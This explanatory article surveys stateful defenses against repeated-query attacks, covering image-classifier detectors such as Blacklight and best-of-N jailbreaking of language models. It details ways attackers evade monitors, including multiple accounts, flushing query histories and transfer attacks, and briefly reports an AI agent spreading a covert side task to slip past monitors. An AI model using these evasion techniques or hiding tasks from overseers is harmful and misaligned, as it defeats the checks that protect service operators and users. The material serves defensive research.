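# Query-history defenses against repeated-query attacks on randomized models

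## What are repeated-query attacks and stateful defenses?

A repeated-query attack tries to make a machine-learning model fail by sending it many related inputs. The attacker may use each answer to adjust the next input, or may just keep asking until a rare bad answer turns up. A stateful defense keeps a record of earlier queries, called the query history, and uses it to help judge each new query, while a stateless defense judges each query alone. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the stateful approach for image classifiers, after researchers had found serious flaws in most published stateless defenses. Language model services have since run into a related problem, where people can spread a harmful task over many requests that look innocent individually.

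### Fooling a classifier from the outside

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Given a photograph of a dog, it returns the label "dog", sometimes with a confidence score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change the label. A person still sees a dog in the altered photograph, but the classifier returns "cat". Formally, for a classifier f and an original image x, an adversarial example x′ satisfies f(x′) ≠ f(x) while the distance between x and x′ is below a small bound ε.

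An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which pixels to change, but a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label. Recent decision-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

An attacker who sees only labels can run the attack on the dog photograph backwards, starting from a picture that the classifier already labels "cat" and moving it toward the dog photograph in small steps while checking that the label stays "cat". To estimate which direction to move next, the attacker sends a set of slightly different copies of the current picture and notes which ones change the label. Chen and colleagues point out that this estimate is accurate only if the copies are close together. The attack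 therefore produces a long run of near-identical pictures, which a defender can look for.

### Where the randomness comes from

A randomized model can answer the same input differently on different tries. Some defenders add this randomness on purpose. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds Gaussian noise (random changes drawn from a bell curve) to every query. The model may then label a picture near the border between two categories "dog" on one try and "cat" on another. Randomized smoothing also uses Gaussian noise, but it returns the most likely label under that noise, so its answers vary much less.

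A defender can also choose among models at random. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) analyzes a scheme in which the defender trains several classifiers on different subsets of the input's features and lets any one of them answer at a given time. If the group gives an input a 0.8 probability of being legitimate, about one answer in five will carry the other label.

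Language models usually need no added randomness. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step the software picks the next token at random, weighted by probability. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives an example in which tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.5 on the running total, the model picks A or B and never C. Lowering a setting called temperature reduces the randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token.

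Even that does not make a hosted model repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to server load. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so rounding makes the sums differ slightly. Some services have also removed the setting. According to OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and the other sampling controls.

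A randomized model may refuse a request ninety-nine times and comply on the hundredth, so one refusal gives the defender little assurance that later attempts will fail.

### Repeats, variants and fragments

A repeat is the same input sent again. If someone asks a chatbot for a café name five times in the same words, they have sent one query and four repeats. Repeating a query to a fully deterministic model would be pointless because it would return the same answer each time.

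A variant is an altered version of an earlier input, sent with the same aim. Examples include the café owner's reworded question, a picture that a photographer uploads several times with different crops, and the near-identical dog pictures.

A fragment is one part of a larger task that the sender has split up. Suppose somebody planning a surprise party asks, in separate conversations, for a quiet restaurant, a cake recipe and a pretext for getting a friend out of the house on Friday. No single request mentions a party. Security researchers use the term "decomposition attack" when the whole task is harmful and the attacker sends the fragments separately, then combines the answers elsewhere. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes a case from a threat report in which people seeking remote jobs under false identities asked a language model for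 cover letters and answers to interview questions, which honest applicants also request every day.

A defender can catch repeats with an exact lookup, but detecting variants requires a measure of similarity. Fragments may not resemble one another at all (a cake recipe and a restaurant tip, for example), so the defender has to judge what the answers would provide when combined. A result about image variants may therefore not hold for fragments of a text task.

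### The parts of a stateful defense

Most image defenses fit the breakdown that Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) give in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. These defenses add four parts to the protected model: a feature extractor that turns each query into a compact code, a store of past codes, a procedure for comparing codes, and an action to take on a match. When a query arrives, the system computes its code, compares it with the stored codes, and adds it to the store. If no stored code is too close, the model answers. In the notation of *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023), a defense with extractor H and similarity threshold τ flags a query x if ‖H(x) − H(x_h)‖ ≤ τ for any stored query x_h.

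Stateful defenses differ in what they store. Chen and colleagues keep codes instead of images, partly because full copies take up space and put users' privacy at risk. For language models, Brown and colleagues propose a buffer of past queries and responses, since nobody can judge fragments without their content. A longer record is not enough by itself. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent spread a covert side task over several code submissions. Monitors that only received more history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

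A defense's store of past queries may cover a fixed period or a fixed number of queries. Blacklight, an image defense from 2022, empties its store about once a day. An attacker could wait for each reset, but according to Feng and colleagues, the Blacklight paper estimated that the fastest successful attack would then take about three years. That estimate depends on the attack needing many similar queries, and an attack that needed only a handful would take far less time.

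A stateful defense can keep a separate query history for each session or account, or one history for the whole service. Per-account histories let the operator ban an attacker's account, but the attacker can open another and start with a clean record. Blacklight compares each query with those of all users, so extra accounts do not help. However, any customer's query may then accidentally match a stranger's. When Blacklight finds a match, it rejects the query and takes no action against the account. An operator can also use account linkage, which pools the histories of accounts that appear to belong to one person or group, but this may merge unrelated people or miss a connection.

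Many stateful defenses measure similarity by comparing a new query with each stored query, one at a time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that a single match is weak evidence because legitimate queries sometimes look alike by chance. A detector can instead use the average distance to the k nearest stored queries, but it must first collect k of them. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) calculates that this allows at most one detection for every k + 1 queries. Some stateful defenses don't measure similarity between queries. Boundary Detection, for example, flags a series of inputs for which the classifier's top two classes are almost equally probable, a sign that someone is probing the boundary between them.

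When the defense flags a query, the operator can refuse it, ban the account or pass the case to a person for review. Refusal is quick and mild, but it gives the attacker a hint about where the threshold lies. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying a ban by a random number of queries for much the same reason. With language models, a check on the request alone can finish before the first word of the answer appears, but a check on the answer must either hold the text back or release the opening before it can block the rest.

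### What the attacker can do

A threat model is the list of powers that a defender assumes the attacker has. In the usual one, the attacker sees outputs but not parameters, can pay for queries and may open more accounts. An adaptive attacker also knows the kind of defense in use and adjusts to it. NIST insists on tests against adaptive attackers because researchers have repeatedly published defenses that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

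Researchers disagree most about how hard it is for an attacker to get new accounts. Chen and colleagues assume that each one requires something hard to obtain, such as a valid credit card or phone number, and measure their defense by the number of accounts an attacker uses up. Feng and colleagues consider new accounts easy to get, which would make a separate query history for each account trivial to defeat. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, go further and assume the attacker can send any request through a new identity that the service cannot link to earlier ones, then combine the answers outside the service. Which assumption is realistic probably depends on the service, since a free chatbot is very different from a business platform that verifies its customers.

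### Counting successes and false alarms

The attack success rate is the share of targets that the attacker achieves within a stated budget. The rate means little without that budget. Brown and colleagues allow twelve calls to the guarded model for each task, and a rate at twelve calls is not directly comparable with a rate at a thousand.

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate queries, conversations or users that a defense flags. It tends to rise with the share of attacks caught, because a threshold loose enough to match more distant variants of a query also matches more unrelated queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives stills from a CCTV camera as an example of harmless queries that may look nearly the same for hours.

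Operators can stop or review only a small fraction of ordinary traffic, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* treats the share of attacks caught at a chosen false positive rate as a key measure. Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger a flag, and they acknowledge that a lower rate may be needed in practice. On a service with ten million legitimate queries a day, 0.1% is 10,000 false flags a day. The false positive rate per customer can also be much higher than the rate per query. A customer who sends 1,000 legitimate queries, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a flag, has about a 63% chance of at least one.

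An overall false positive rate can also hide errors concentrated in one group of requests. Sun and colleagues therefore measure the rate separately for two groups of legitimate traffic: requests for the same functions as an attacker's fragments, and unrelated background requests. If the first group makes up 1% of legitimate requests, a defense could block all of it and still have an overall false positive rate of 1%. The researchers limit the rate to 1% for the first group and 0.5% for the second.

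### Attacks that leave no history

Some attackers build an adversarial example on a surrogate, a model whose parameters they can access, and then send it to the target. This can work because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another model trained for the same task, a property called transferability. In the setting of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker makes zero queries to the target while building the example. The finished example can arrive as a single query with no related queries before it. Chen and colleagues state that their method cannot, by definition, detect such attacks. Attackers who train the surrogate on the target's own answers do leave a trail of queries, but those who download a public model do not.

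In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) measured how much damage attackers can do using public models, testing 24 such models and 11 attack methods. An undefended classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, fell from 80% accuracy to zero under the strongest transfer attack. A classifier they trained specifically against such attacks kept about 62% accuracy, and lost only around two points on ordinary images. This protection comes from training, so it can work alongside a query history. Chen and colleagues proposed a similar pairing in 2019.

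Images prepared on surrogate models can still work as attacks on current commercial systems. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 for such attacks. Jailbreaks, which are text prompts that get around a model's safeguards, can also transfer from one model to another. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested 20 open-weight models and found that a jailbreak transfers more often when it works strongly on the first model and when the two models represent text in similar ways.

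Randomness helps the defender slightly here, because a prepared input may succeed against a randomized model on only some tries. If an attacker keeps resending the input until it works, the query history records the repeats.

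## How much does asking again help against a randomized model?

Repeating a query many times makes a rare failure likely to occur at least once, and it lets an attacker average out the random noise in the model's outputs. A single failure is enough for an attacker who wants one bad answer from a language model. Averaging matters more to an attacker who is changing an image step by step so that a classifier mislabels it, and who needs to know whether the last change helped.

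### Waiting for a lucky draw

Suppose a randomized model fails on some input with probability p each time, independently of earlier tries. It withstands one try with probability 1 − p and N tries in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure in N tries is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 299. The first failure takes 1/p tries on average, or 100 here. When p is small, the chance depends almost entirely on the product of N and p, so a defender who makes failures ten times rarer forces the attacker to send about ten times as many queries for the same chance of success. In a deterministic model, p is 0 or 1 for each input.

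The formula assumes a fixed p and fresh randomness on every try. It also covers variants of the query if the attacker draws each one at random in the same way, with p averaged over the possible variants. It doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each answer, and such an attacker may do better.

### Averaging out the noise

Suppose a defender adds noise with a standard deviation (its typical size) of 0.1 to a confidence score. The attacker can't tell from a single answer whether a small change to the picture moved the score by 0.03. The variances of independent errors add, so the average of n repeats has a standard deviation of 0.1/√n. It takes 100 repeats to reduce the noise to 0.01 and 10,000 to reduce it to 0.001.

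Averaging also works on labels, and the noise can then reveal information that a label-only service would otherwise hide. If noise makes a classifier answer "cat" on 30% of tries, 100 repeats estimate that share to within about five percentage points, which helps the attacker judge how close the input is to the decision boundary. A deterministic classifier would have answered "dog" every time, so the attacker could not have learned this by repeating the query.

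The average converges to the score of a smoothed model, which is the mean over all the noise the defender might add, not to the score of the original model. More noise can increase the difference between the two models. Qin and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the number of queries an attack needs. For large noise, this bound grows roughly with the square of the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's test steps. Attackers can respond with larger steps, but these estimate less accurately which direction to move. On ImageNet, steps five times larger raised the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to 23% and 26%.

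Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has only a limited effect when the noise is large. That seems right, but large noise also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and small noise gave little protection. When the defender's noise was only as large as the attacker's step, one attack almost never failed. They also point out that randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies, does some of the averaging that the attacker would otherwise have to do.

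Researchers who test randomized defenses also average, usually with full access to the model's parameters. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this method, called expectation over transformation, as the standard evaluation for such defenses. It can considerably change how robust a defense appears. DiffPure adds random noise to a picture, then cleans it with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) before passing it to a classifier. Its developers reported a robust accuracy, the share of pictures still classified correctly under attack, of 71%. A later test found 51%, and *ADBM* (2024) found 46% using many averaging steps. Not all of that drop comes from averaging, since the last test also computed the model's gradients in full.

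### Fresh noise against a fixed seed

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied an attacker who only resends the same input and looks at the label. They called this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. They compared a classifier that draws fresh noise for every query with one that fixes the seed of its random-number generator and so adds the same noise every time.

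Let c be the chance that the fresh-noise classifier labels a given picture correctly on one try. It labels the picture correctly N times in a row with probability c^N. The fixed-seed version is either always right or always wrong on that picture, and a randomly chosen seed makes it right with probability c. Since c^N is never larger than c, the fresh-noise version does no better on average, and it does worse whenever 0 < c < 1 and the attacker asks more than once. With c = 90% and ten tries, the fresh-noise version has a 35% chance of being right every time, compared with 90% for the fixed-seed version.

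The inequality holds on average over seeds and pictures. With an unlucky seed, the defender's model will get a particular picture wrong on every try, whereas with fresh noise it would sometimes get that picture right.

Lucas and colleagues took test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and classified 100,000 noisy copies of each. They grouped the results into votes of different sizes, up to the 100 copies used in the original version of randomized smoothing, and calculated how often at least one of N votes would be wrong. As N grew, accuracy stayed level with a fixed seed but fell below that level with fresh noise at every vote size, including 100. Larger votes make the answers less variable, which slows the attacker but doesn't remove the weakness.

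Randomness could still be useful if it hinders attackers who optimize their inputs, so the researchers attacked both versions of three defenses with a standard method that uses the model's parameters. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once each vote included around five copies. For a defense that cleans pictures with an energy-based model (a network that also scores how natural a picture looks), the two versions were nearly identical in robustness.

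DiffPure was the exception. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed seed and 83% when it alternated between two. With three noise patterns, it matched the fresh-noise result. Lucas and colleagues take this as evidence that most of the protection comes from the cleaning step. But fixing the seed lowered accuracy by 21 points, which is a large drop, so some variety in the noise did hinder this attack. The 88% also depends on the attack, so it isn't comparable with the 46% in *ADBM*, which used a different one.

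Fixing the seed can also invalidate a randomized smoothing certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that no alteration below a certain size changes the label. The guarantee relies on fresh random samples, so it no longer holds once the attacker knows the fixed noise. But a deterministic defense is easier to test, because researchers can search a small region around a picture point by point. Lucas and colleagues tried this on a deterministic defense already known to be weak. Their grid search found 95% of the known vulnerable pictures, while a single run of the standard attack found 63%. They advise defenders to avoid randomness where they can.

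Evaluations that measure a defense's typical behavior can miss the risk from a persistent attacker. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) shows that judging a randomized cleaning defense by one run per picture gives very unstable results, and it also reports majority verdicts over 50 runs. The majority verdict is a steadier measure of typical behavior, but it counts a picture as robust even if the defense gets it wrong on 40% of runs. An attacker with ten tries on that picture would beat the defense at least once 99% of the time.

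### Asking a language model again

Language models can also respond differently when a harmful request is repeated. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests, unchanged, to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial help or full compliance) on different tries. Some of these requests varied only between refusal and partial help, so the average fell from 25% to 11% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal.

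Setting the temperature to zero reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them. One model gave identical text for all five seeds on 73% of requests, and another did so on only 18%. Among requests where Larsen saw any full compliance, the median expected wait for it was two tries. That median excludes every request that never produced compliance in 20 tries, so we can learn little from it about rare failures.

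Varying a request works much better than repeating it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports that 500 randomly altered versions of each request succeeded on 24% to 68% of targets for three commercial models of the time, which was 3.5 to 22 times the rate for 500 unchanged repeats. At temperature zero, repeats gained almost nothing. An attacker therefore has a reason to vary requests even if nobody is looking for exact copies. Chance still affects the result after a variant has worked, since sending successful variants again produced harmful answers only about 20% of the time.

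### Why average success rates can resemble a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate across their whole set of targets rose with the number of tries, N, and that its negative logarithm followed a power law, aN^−b. When success is already high, each tenfold increase in tries therefore cuts the share of surviving targets by about the same factor. This is much slower than the exponential fall predicted by the formula for a single target.

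Averaging over easy and hard targets explains the difference. Take three equally common kinds of target, with failure chances of 10%, 1% and 0.1% per try:

| Tries | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Each column rises quickly once the number of tries is large enough, but the average rises slowly because harder targets always remain. Putting the average chance of 3.7% per try into the single-target formula would predict 98% success after 100 tries, far above the true 58%.

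Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved when such an average becomes a true power law. Under mild conditions, the exponent is b if and only if the density of targets with per-try chance p behaves like p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. A power law therefore requires enough nearly impossible targets, distributed in this way. This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the earlier data. Attacks on it succeeded for every target within the budget, so it had no such group of hard targets, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

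Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast the success of large attacks from small tests in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the chance of breaking a target on a single try varies across targets according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of targets that survive N tries then falls in proportion to N^−α. A smaller α means that more targets have a chance near zero and that success grows more slowly with N. If 40% of targets survive 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16% should survive 1,000.

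Using 100 tries per target, this method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12 points, largely because it assumes that a target that survived 100 tries will never be broken. In the same study, one attack on GPT-4.1 mini started out less successful than another but overtook it by the fifteenth try, so success on a single try is a poor guide to which attack is more dangerous.

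Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of the per-try chance roughly follows a bell curve (a log-normal distribution), which has fewer extremely hard targets than the Beta model. The exponent then has no fixed value, and the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. For two small open models, forecasts of the share of surviving targets, extrapolated from 100 variants to 10,000, were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with roughly 1.7 and 2 for the Beta model.

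If Biroli is right, a forecast with a fixed exponent will tend to understate how often an attacker succeeds after many attempts. Hughes and colleagues had already seen some sign of this, since their power-law forecasts were too low for the models with the highest final success rates. But the evidence for the log-normal model so far comes from open models of at most nine billion parameters, and mainly from one set of 400 requests. With so few requests, the hardest one eventually dominates the average, which is enough by itself to make the curve exponential.

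Biroli also separates the number of variants from the number of answers to each variant, two budgets that other studies merge. Each variant has its own chance of success, which is the same each time it is asked. At first, asking the same variant again helps about as much as trying a new one, but further repeats help less because some variants are unlikely to succeed.

Safety training can lower the success rate at every number of tries. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), random variants succeeded on 98% of targets for the original Llama 2 7B after 7,200 tries, and on 14% after the new training. With another training method, the success rate leveled off at 58% after about 6,000 tries. That plateau doesn't show that the remaining targets are safe, because a few thousand tries can't distinguish a zero chance of success per try from a one-in-a-million chance.

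### Errors in counting tries and successes

All these estimates assume that the N tries are different attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that 100 tries in part of their experiment were in effect one attempt copied 100 times, because the request was the same each time and the model ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed. They corrected the settings, reran everything and now recommend checking the share of distinct answers, which was 97% to 100% in their valid runs. A low share can also have a harmless cause, since a filter that blocks every try may return the same stock refusal.

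Records of genuine attempts can be used to estimate an attack's success rate for smaller budgets. If the model failed in k of M recorded answers, the chance that N answers picked at random from the M include at least one failure is exactly 1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N), where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. For example, one failure in 100 answers gives a 10% chance for a budget of ten.

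A defense that stops more individual tries can still lose more targets. One defense that Zhang and colleagues tested stopped 99.8% of tries but lost 12 of 100 targets within 100 tries each. Another stopped only 95.6% of tries but lost 10 targets. Presumably the second defense failed repeatedly on the same few targets, and each target counts only once in the total.

Graders are a more serious source of error. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests, each 100 times in its original wording. A check for refusal phrases counted success on every request. A trained classifier counted success on 80% of them, and a stricter grader, which scored how specific and convincing the answers were, on 50%. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Many of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained no refusal.

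When the researchers asked only once, the result was 0% under all three automated graders, so the increase to roughly half is probably real. However, the researchers tested only one small, old model, and nobody has independently validated the stricter grader for this task.

The chance of at least one grading mistake grows with repeated tries by the same formula as the chance of at least one model failure. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader which wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, would report success on about 39.5% of targets after 50 tries even if the attack never worked. After 100 tries the figure would be 63%, the same as for a model that actually fails 1% of the time.

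Graders can be random too. In Larsen's study, when a model gave five identical answers to a request, the grader still gave them mixed verdicts for 0.2% of such requests with one model and 5.8% with another. The Beta model of Feng, Liu and colleagues treats the grader as part of each try, so an answer that the grader calls harmful by chance counts as a successful attack. Biroli had people check the flagged answers without knowing the graders' verdicts, and they judged 14% of one grader's flagged answers harmful and 79% of another's.

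False flags can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a target once the grader reported a success, then reviewed the flagged answers by hand. If the review overturned a flag, they counted the attack on that target as a failure, even though it had tries left. This makes some of their curves level off at large N, wrongly suggesting that the attack had reached its limit.

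## How do image classifiers detect attacks from past queries?

The detector that Chen and colleagues built in 2019 keeps a separate query history for each account. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) keeps one history for the whole service. Both defenses look for clusters of similar images in these histories. Both caught the standard attacks of their time, but their designers tested them on public image collections, not on real customers' traffic.

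### Why attacks send clusters of similar pictures

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a dog photograph "cat". A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient, which is the direction of change in the pixels that raises the "cat" score fastest. One common attack, NES (natural evolution strategies), adds random patterns u₁ to uₙ to the current picture x, asks for the score L of each altered copy, and calculates

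gradient ≈ (1/σn) · Σ L(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ

where σ sets the size of the changes. Patterns that raise the score get more weight, so the sum tends to point toward a higher score. The copies have to be close to x, because the score may rise in some direction near x and fall again farther out.

If the service returns only labels, NES needs many more copies. It makes further variations of each altered copy and uses the share labeled "cat" in place of the score. With the default settings Chen and colleagues used (four altered copies and 50 variations of each), one gradient estimate takes 200 queries.

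The Boundary Attack starts from a picture labeled "cat" and doesn't estimate a gradient. It alternates small steps toward the dog photograph with small sideways steps, and keeps only those that leave the label unchanged. These steps follow the boundary between the two labels, and each picture differs only slightly from the last.

The attacker's pictures also stay similar to each other because the finished picture has to look almost the same as the dog photograph. In several attacks on ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues found that the distance between consecutive queries was, on average, 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two randomly chosen ImageNet photographs.

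An attacker who will accept any misclassified image doesn't need to send a cluster of similar queries. Chen and colleagues' classifier was 92% accurate, so they calculate that someone sending unrelated images would find an error after about 13 tries. Their defense, like the later ones, only protects against attacks that target a particular image.

### The 2019 detector

Chen and colleagues first needed a way to measure how similar two pictures are. Comparing pixels directly works badly because a small rotation or shift changes most pixel values, even though the picture looks the same. They therefore trained an encoder, a small neural network that turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar-looking pictures get similar lists.

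The encoder learned from pairs of pictures. A positive pair was a training picture and an altered copy of it, for example one with a slight rotation, a crop or a change in brightness. A negative pair was two different pictures. Training minimized a contrastive loss, which for codes e is

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

where e₁ and e₂ come from a positive pair and e₃ and e₄ from a negative pair. The first term pulls the codes of similar pictures together. The second pushes the codes of different pictures apart until their distance reaches the margin m. Chen and colleagues set m² to 10, so a negative pair with a squared distance of 4 adds 6 to the loss, and a pair with a squared distance of 12 adds nothing.

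When a query arrives, the detector encodes it, finds the 50 nearest codes in that account's history, and averages the 50 distances. It flags the query if the average is below the similarity threshold. The threshold gives a 0.1% false positive rate when someone sends the whole training set in random order, which for CIFAR-10 means 50 flags among 50,000 pictures.

They chose 50 neighbors as a compromise. Averaging over more neighbors allows a looser threshold at the same false positive rate, so attackers have to spread their pictures farther apart. This benefit levels off around 50, and using more neighbors would delay the first possible detection and take longer to compute.

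After an account is flagged, the operator clears its history and bans the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries. Chen and colleagues also worked out a version that limits what the timing of a ban reveals by banning an account only when its query count reaches a power of two. If no account sends more than 2²⁰ queries, a ban can come at only 21 points, so its timing reveals at most log₂ 21 (about 4.4) bits. However, attackers get more queries out of each account and might need only half as many accounts.

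### Counting the accounts an attacker loses

Every attack eventually succeeded despite the detector. Chen and colleagues measured the detector by how many detections each attack triggered, because the attacker loses an account with each detection. NES needed 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288.

These counts depend almost entirely on the length of the attacks. With 50 neighbors, the detector can flag at most one query in 51, so the query totals allow at most about 6,376 and 289 detections. The detector therefore flagged the attacks nearly as often as it could, but a shorter attack would use up far fewer accounts.

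Later attacks needed fewer queries. In 2023, Feng and colleagues ran six ordinary attacks against the same detector, and none needed more than 21 accounts on average. SurFree, which uses only labels, took 146 queries and three accounts, and Square, which uses scores, took 67 queries and two accounts. Both had an easier goal than the 2019 attacks, since any wrong label counted as a success. Even so, if an attacker needs only two or three accounts, the defense is a weak deterrent unless accounts are very hard to get.

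Chen and colleagues also estimated how much time or money an attacker would need to avoid losing any accounts, by clearing the detector's history before each detection. Their most effective attack, which also disguised its queries, triggered 97 detections. If the detector kept each query for 100 hours, the attacker would have to wait for old queries to expire, and the attack would take over a year. If the detector kept the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could flush the history with unrelated pictures. This would cost about $1,500 in total at Google's prices then, compared with about $20 for an attack on an undefended model. Both estimates are proportional to the number of detections, so an attack that triggered only two would take about eight days with the 100-hour history.

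A customer sending images nonstop at Google's maximum rate would fill about 5.5 GB in 100 hours, which cost 14 cents a month to store.

The detector can also catch adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker surrounds their own pictures with a frame designed to make another company's classifier do a new job, such as sorting photographs of skin lesions. Designing the frame takes many similar queries. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, attacks of 43,680 to 134,400 queries triggered between 83% and 97% of the maximum possible detections. Attackers who first designed the frame on a surrogate model needed far fewer queries and triggered as few as 73 detections. The experiments assumed unlimited storage and didn't include an adaptive attacker.

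The 2019 evaluation also had gaps. Chen and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide, and only a service that returns labels. They describe an attack that could get past the detector if the service also returned scores. They assumed that the encoder would stay secret. They measured the 0.1% false positive rate on unrelated pictures in random order, but a real customer might upload 60 photographs of the same dog, which the encoder would probably treat as similar because of its training.

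### How Blacklight makes and matches fingerprints

Li and colleagues had to compare each query with queries from all users to guard against attackers with many accounts. On a large service, this could mean millions of comparisons per query. Comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes on their server.

Blacklight, a defense published in 2020 and presented in its final form in 2022, speeds up detection by giving each picture a fingerprint. It first rounds the pixel values into bins 50 units wide, which removes most of the tiny changes that attacks make. It then lays the values out in a row and slides a window along them one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values, so a window of 20 values gives 3,053 overlapping segments.

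Blacklight then applies a one-way hash function to each segment. This produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same segment, and nobody can work backward from the number to the pixels. Blacklight also mixes a secret value into the calculation so that attackers can't compute the hashes themselves. The 50 largest hashes form the query's fingerprint, and Blacklight flags the query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

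Here is a small version with made-up hashes, in which each picture has eight pixel values, the window covers three, and the fingerprint keeps the four largest hashes:

| Picture | Pixel values | Bins | Hashes of the six segments | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, 61, 64, 130, 180, 210, 90, 48 | 0 1 1 2 3 4 1 0 | 17, 85, 42, 91, 63, 28 | 91, 85, 63, 42 |
| Variant | 15, 58, 66, 127, 183, 206, 94, 51 | 0 1 1 2 3 4 1 1 | 17, 85, 42, 91, 63, 74 | 91, 85, 74, 63 |
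| Unrelated | 200, 205, 150, 20, 75, 80, 230, 240 | 4 4 3 0 1 1 4 4 | 55, 96, 38, 17, 79, 22 | 96, 79, 55, 38 |

The variant changes all eight pixel values, but only the last one moves to a different bin. That changes one segment, so the two fingerprints still share three of their four hashes. If the rule is to flag anything that shares more than half of the hashes, Blacklight flags the variant. The unrelated picture contains one of the original's segments (0 1 1, with hash 17), but that hash is too small to be included in either fingerprint.

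In the full-size version, a change to one value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 segments. On average, that replaces only about a third of one hash in the fingerprint. Li and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the chance of a flag when D of the N segments differ between two pictures:

P(flag) ≤ Σ C(N − D, j) · C(D, 50 − j) / C(N, 50), summed over j from 26 to 50.

This is the chance that more than 25 of 50 randomly drawn segments are unchanged. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the bound is about 90% when 40% of the segments differ and about 6% when 60% differ. The fingerprint therefore separates near copies from everything else quite sharply, with the cutoff where around half the segments differ. The derivation assumes that the hashes are independent, which is false for pictures with large plain areas because many of their segments are identical. Li and colleagues used a longer window for handwritten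 digits because those images have black backgrounds.

Blacklight looks up each of the 50 hashes in an index to find the stored queries that share the most of them. Searching 100,000 fingerprints took a few milliseconds, and the time barely grew as the store filled, whereas the 2019 detector's search time grew in proportion to the number of stored queries. A Blacklight fingerprint is up to 1,600 bytes long, about three times the size of a 2019 code, but a million of them fit in about 2 GB.

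### What Blacklight caught

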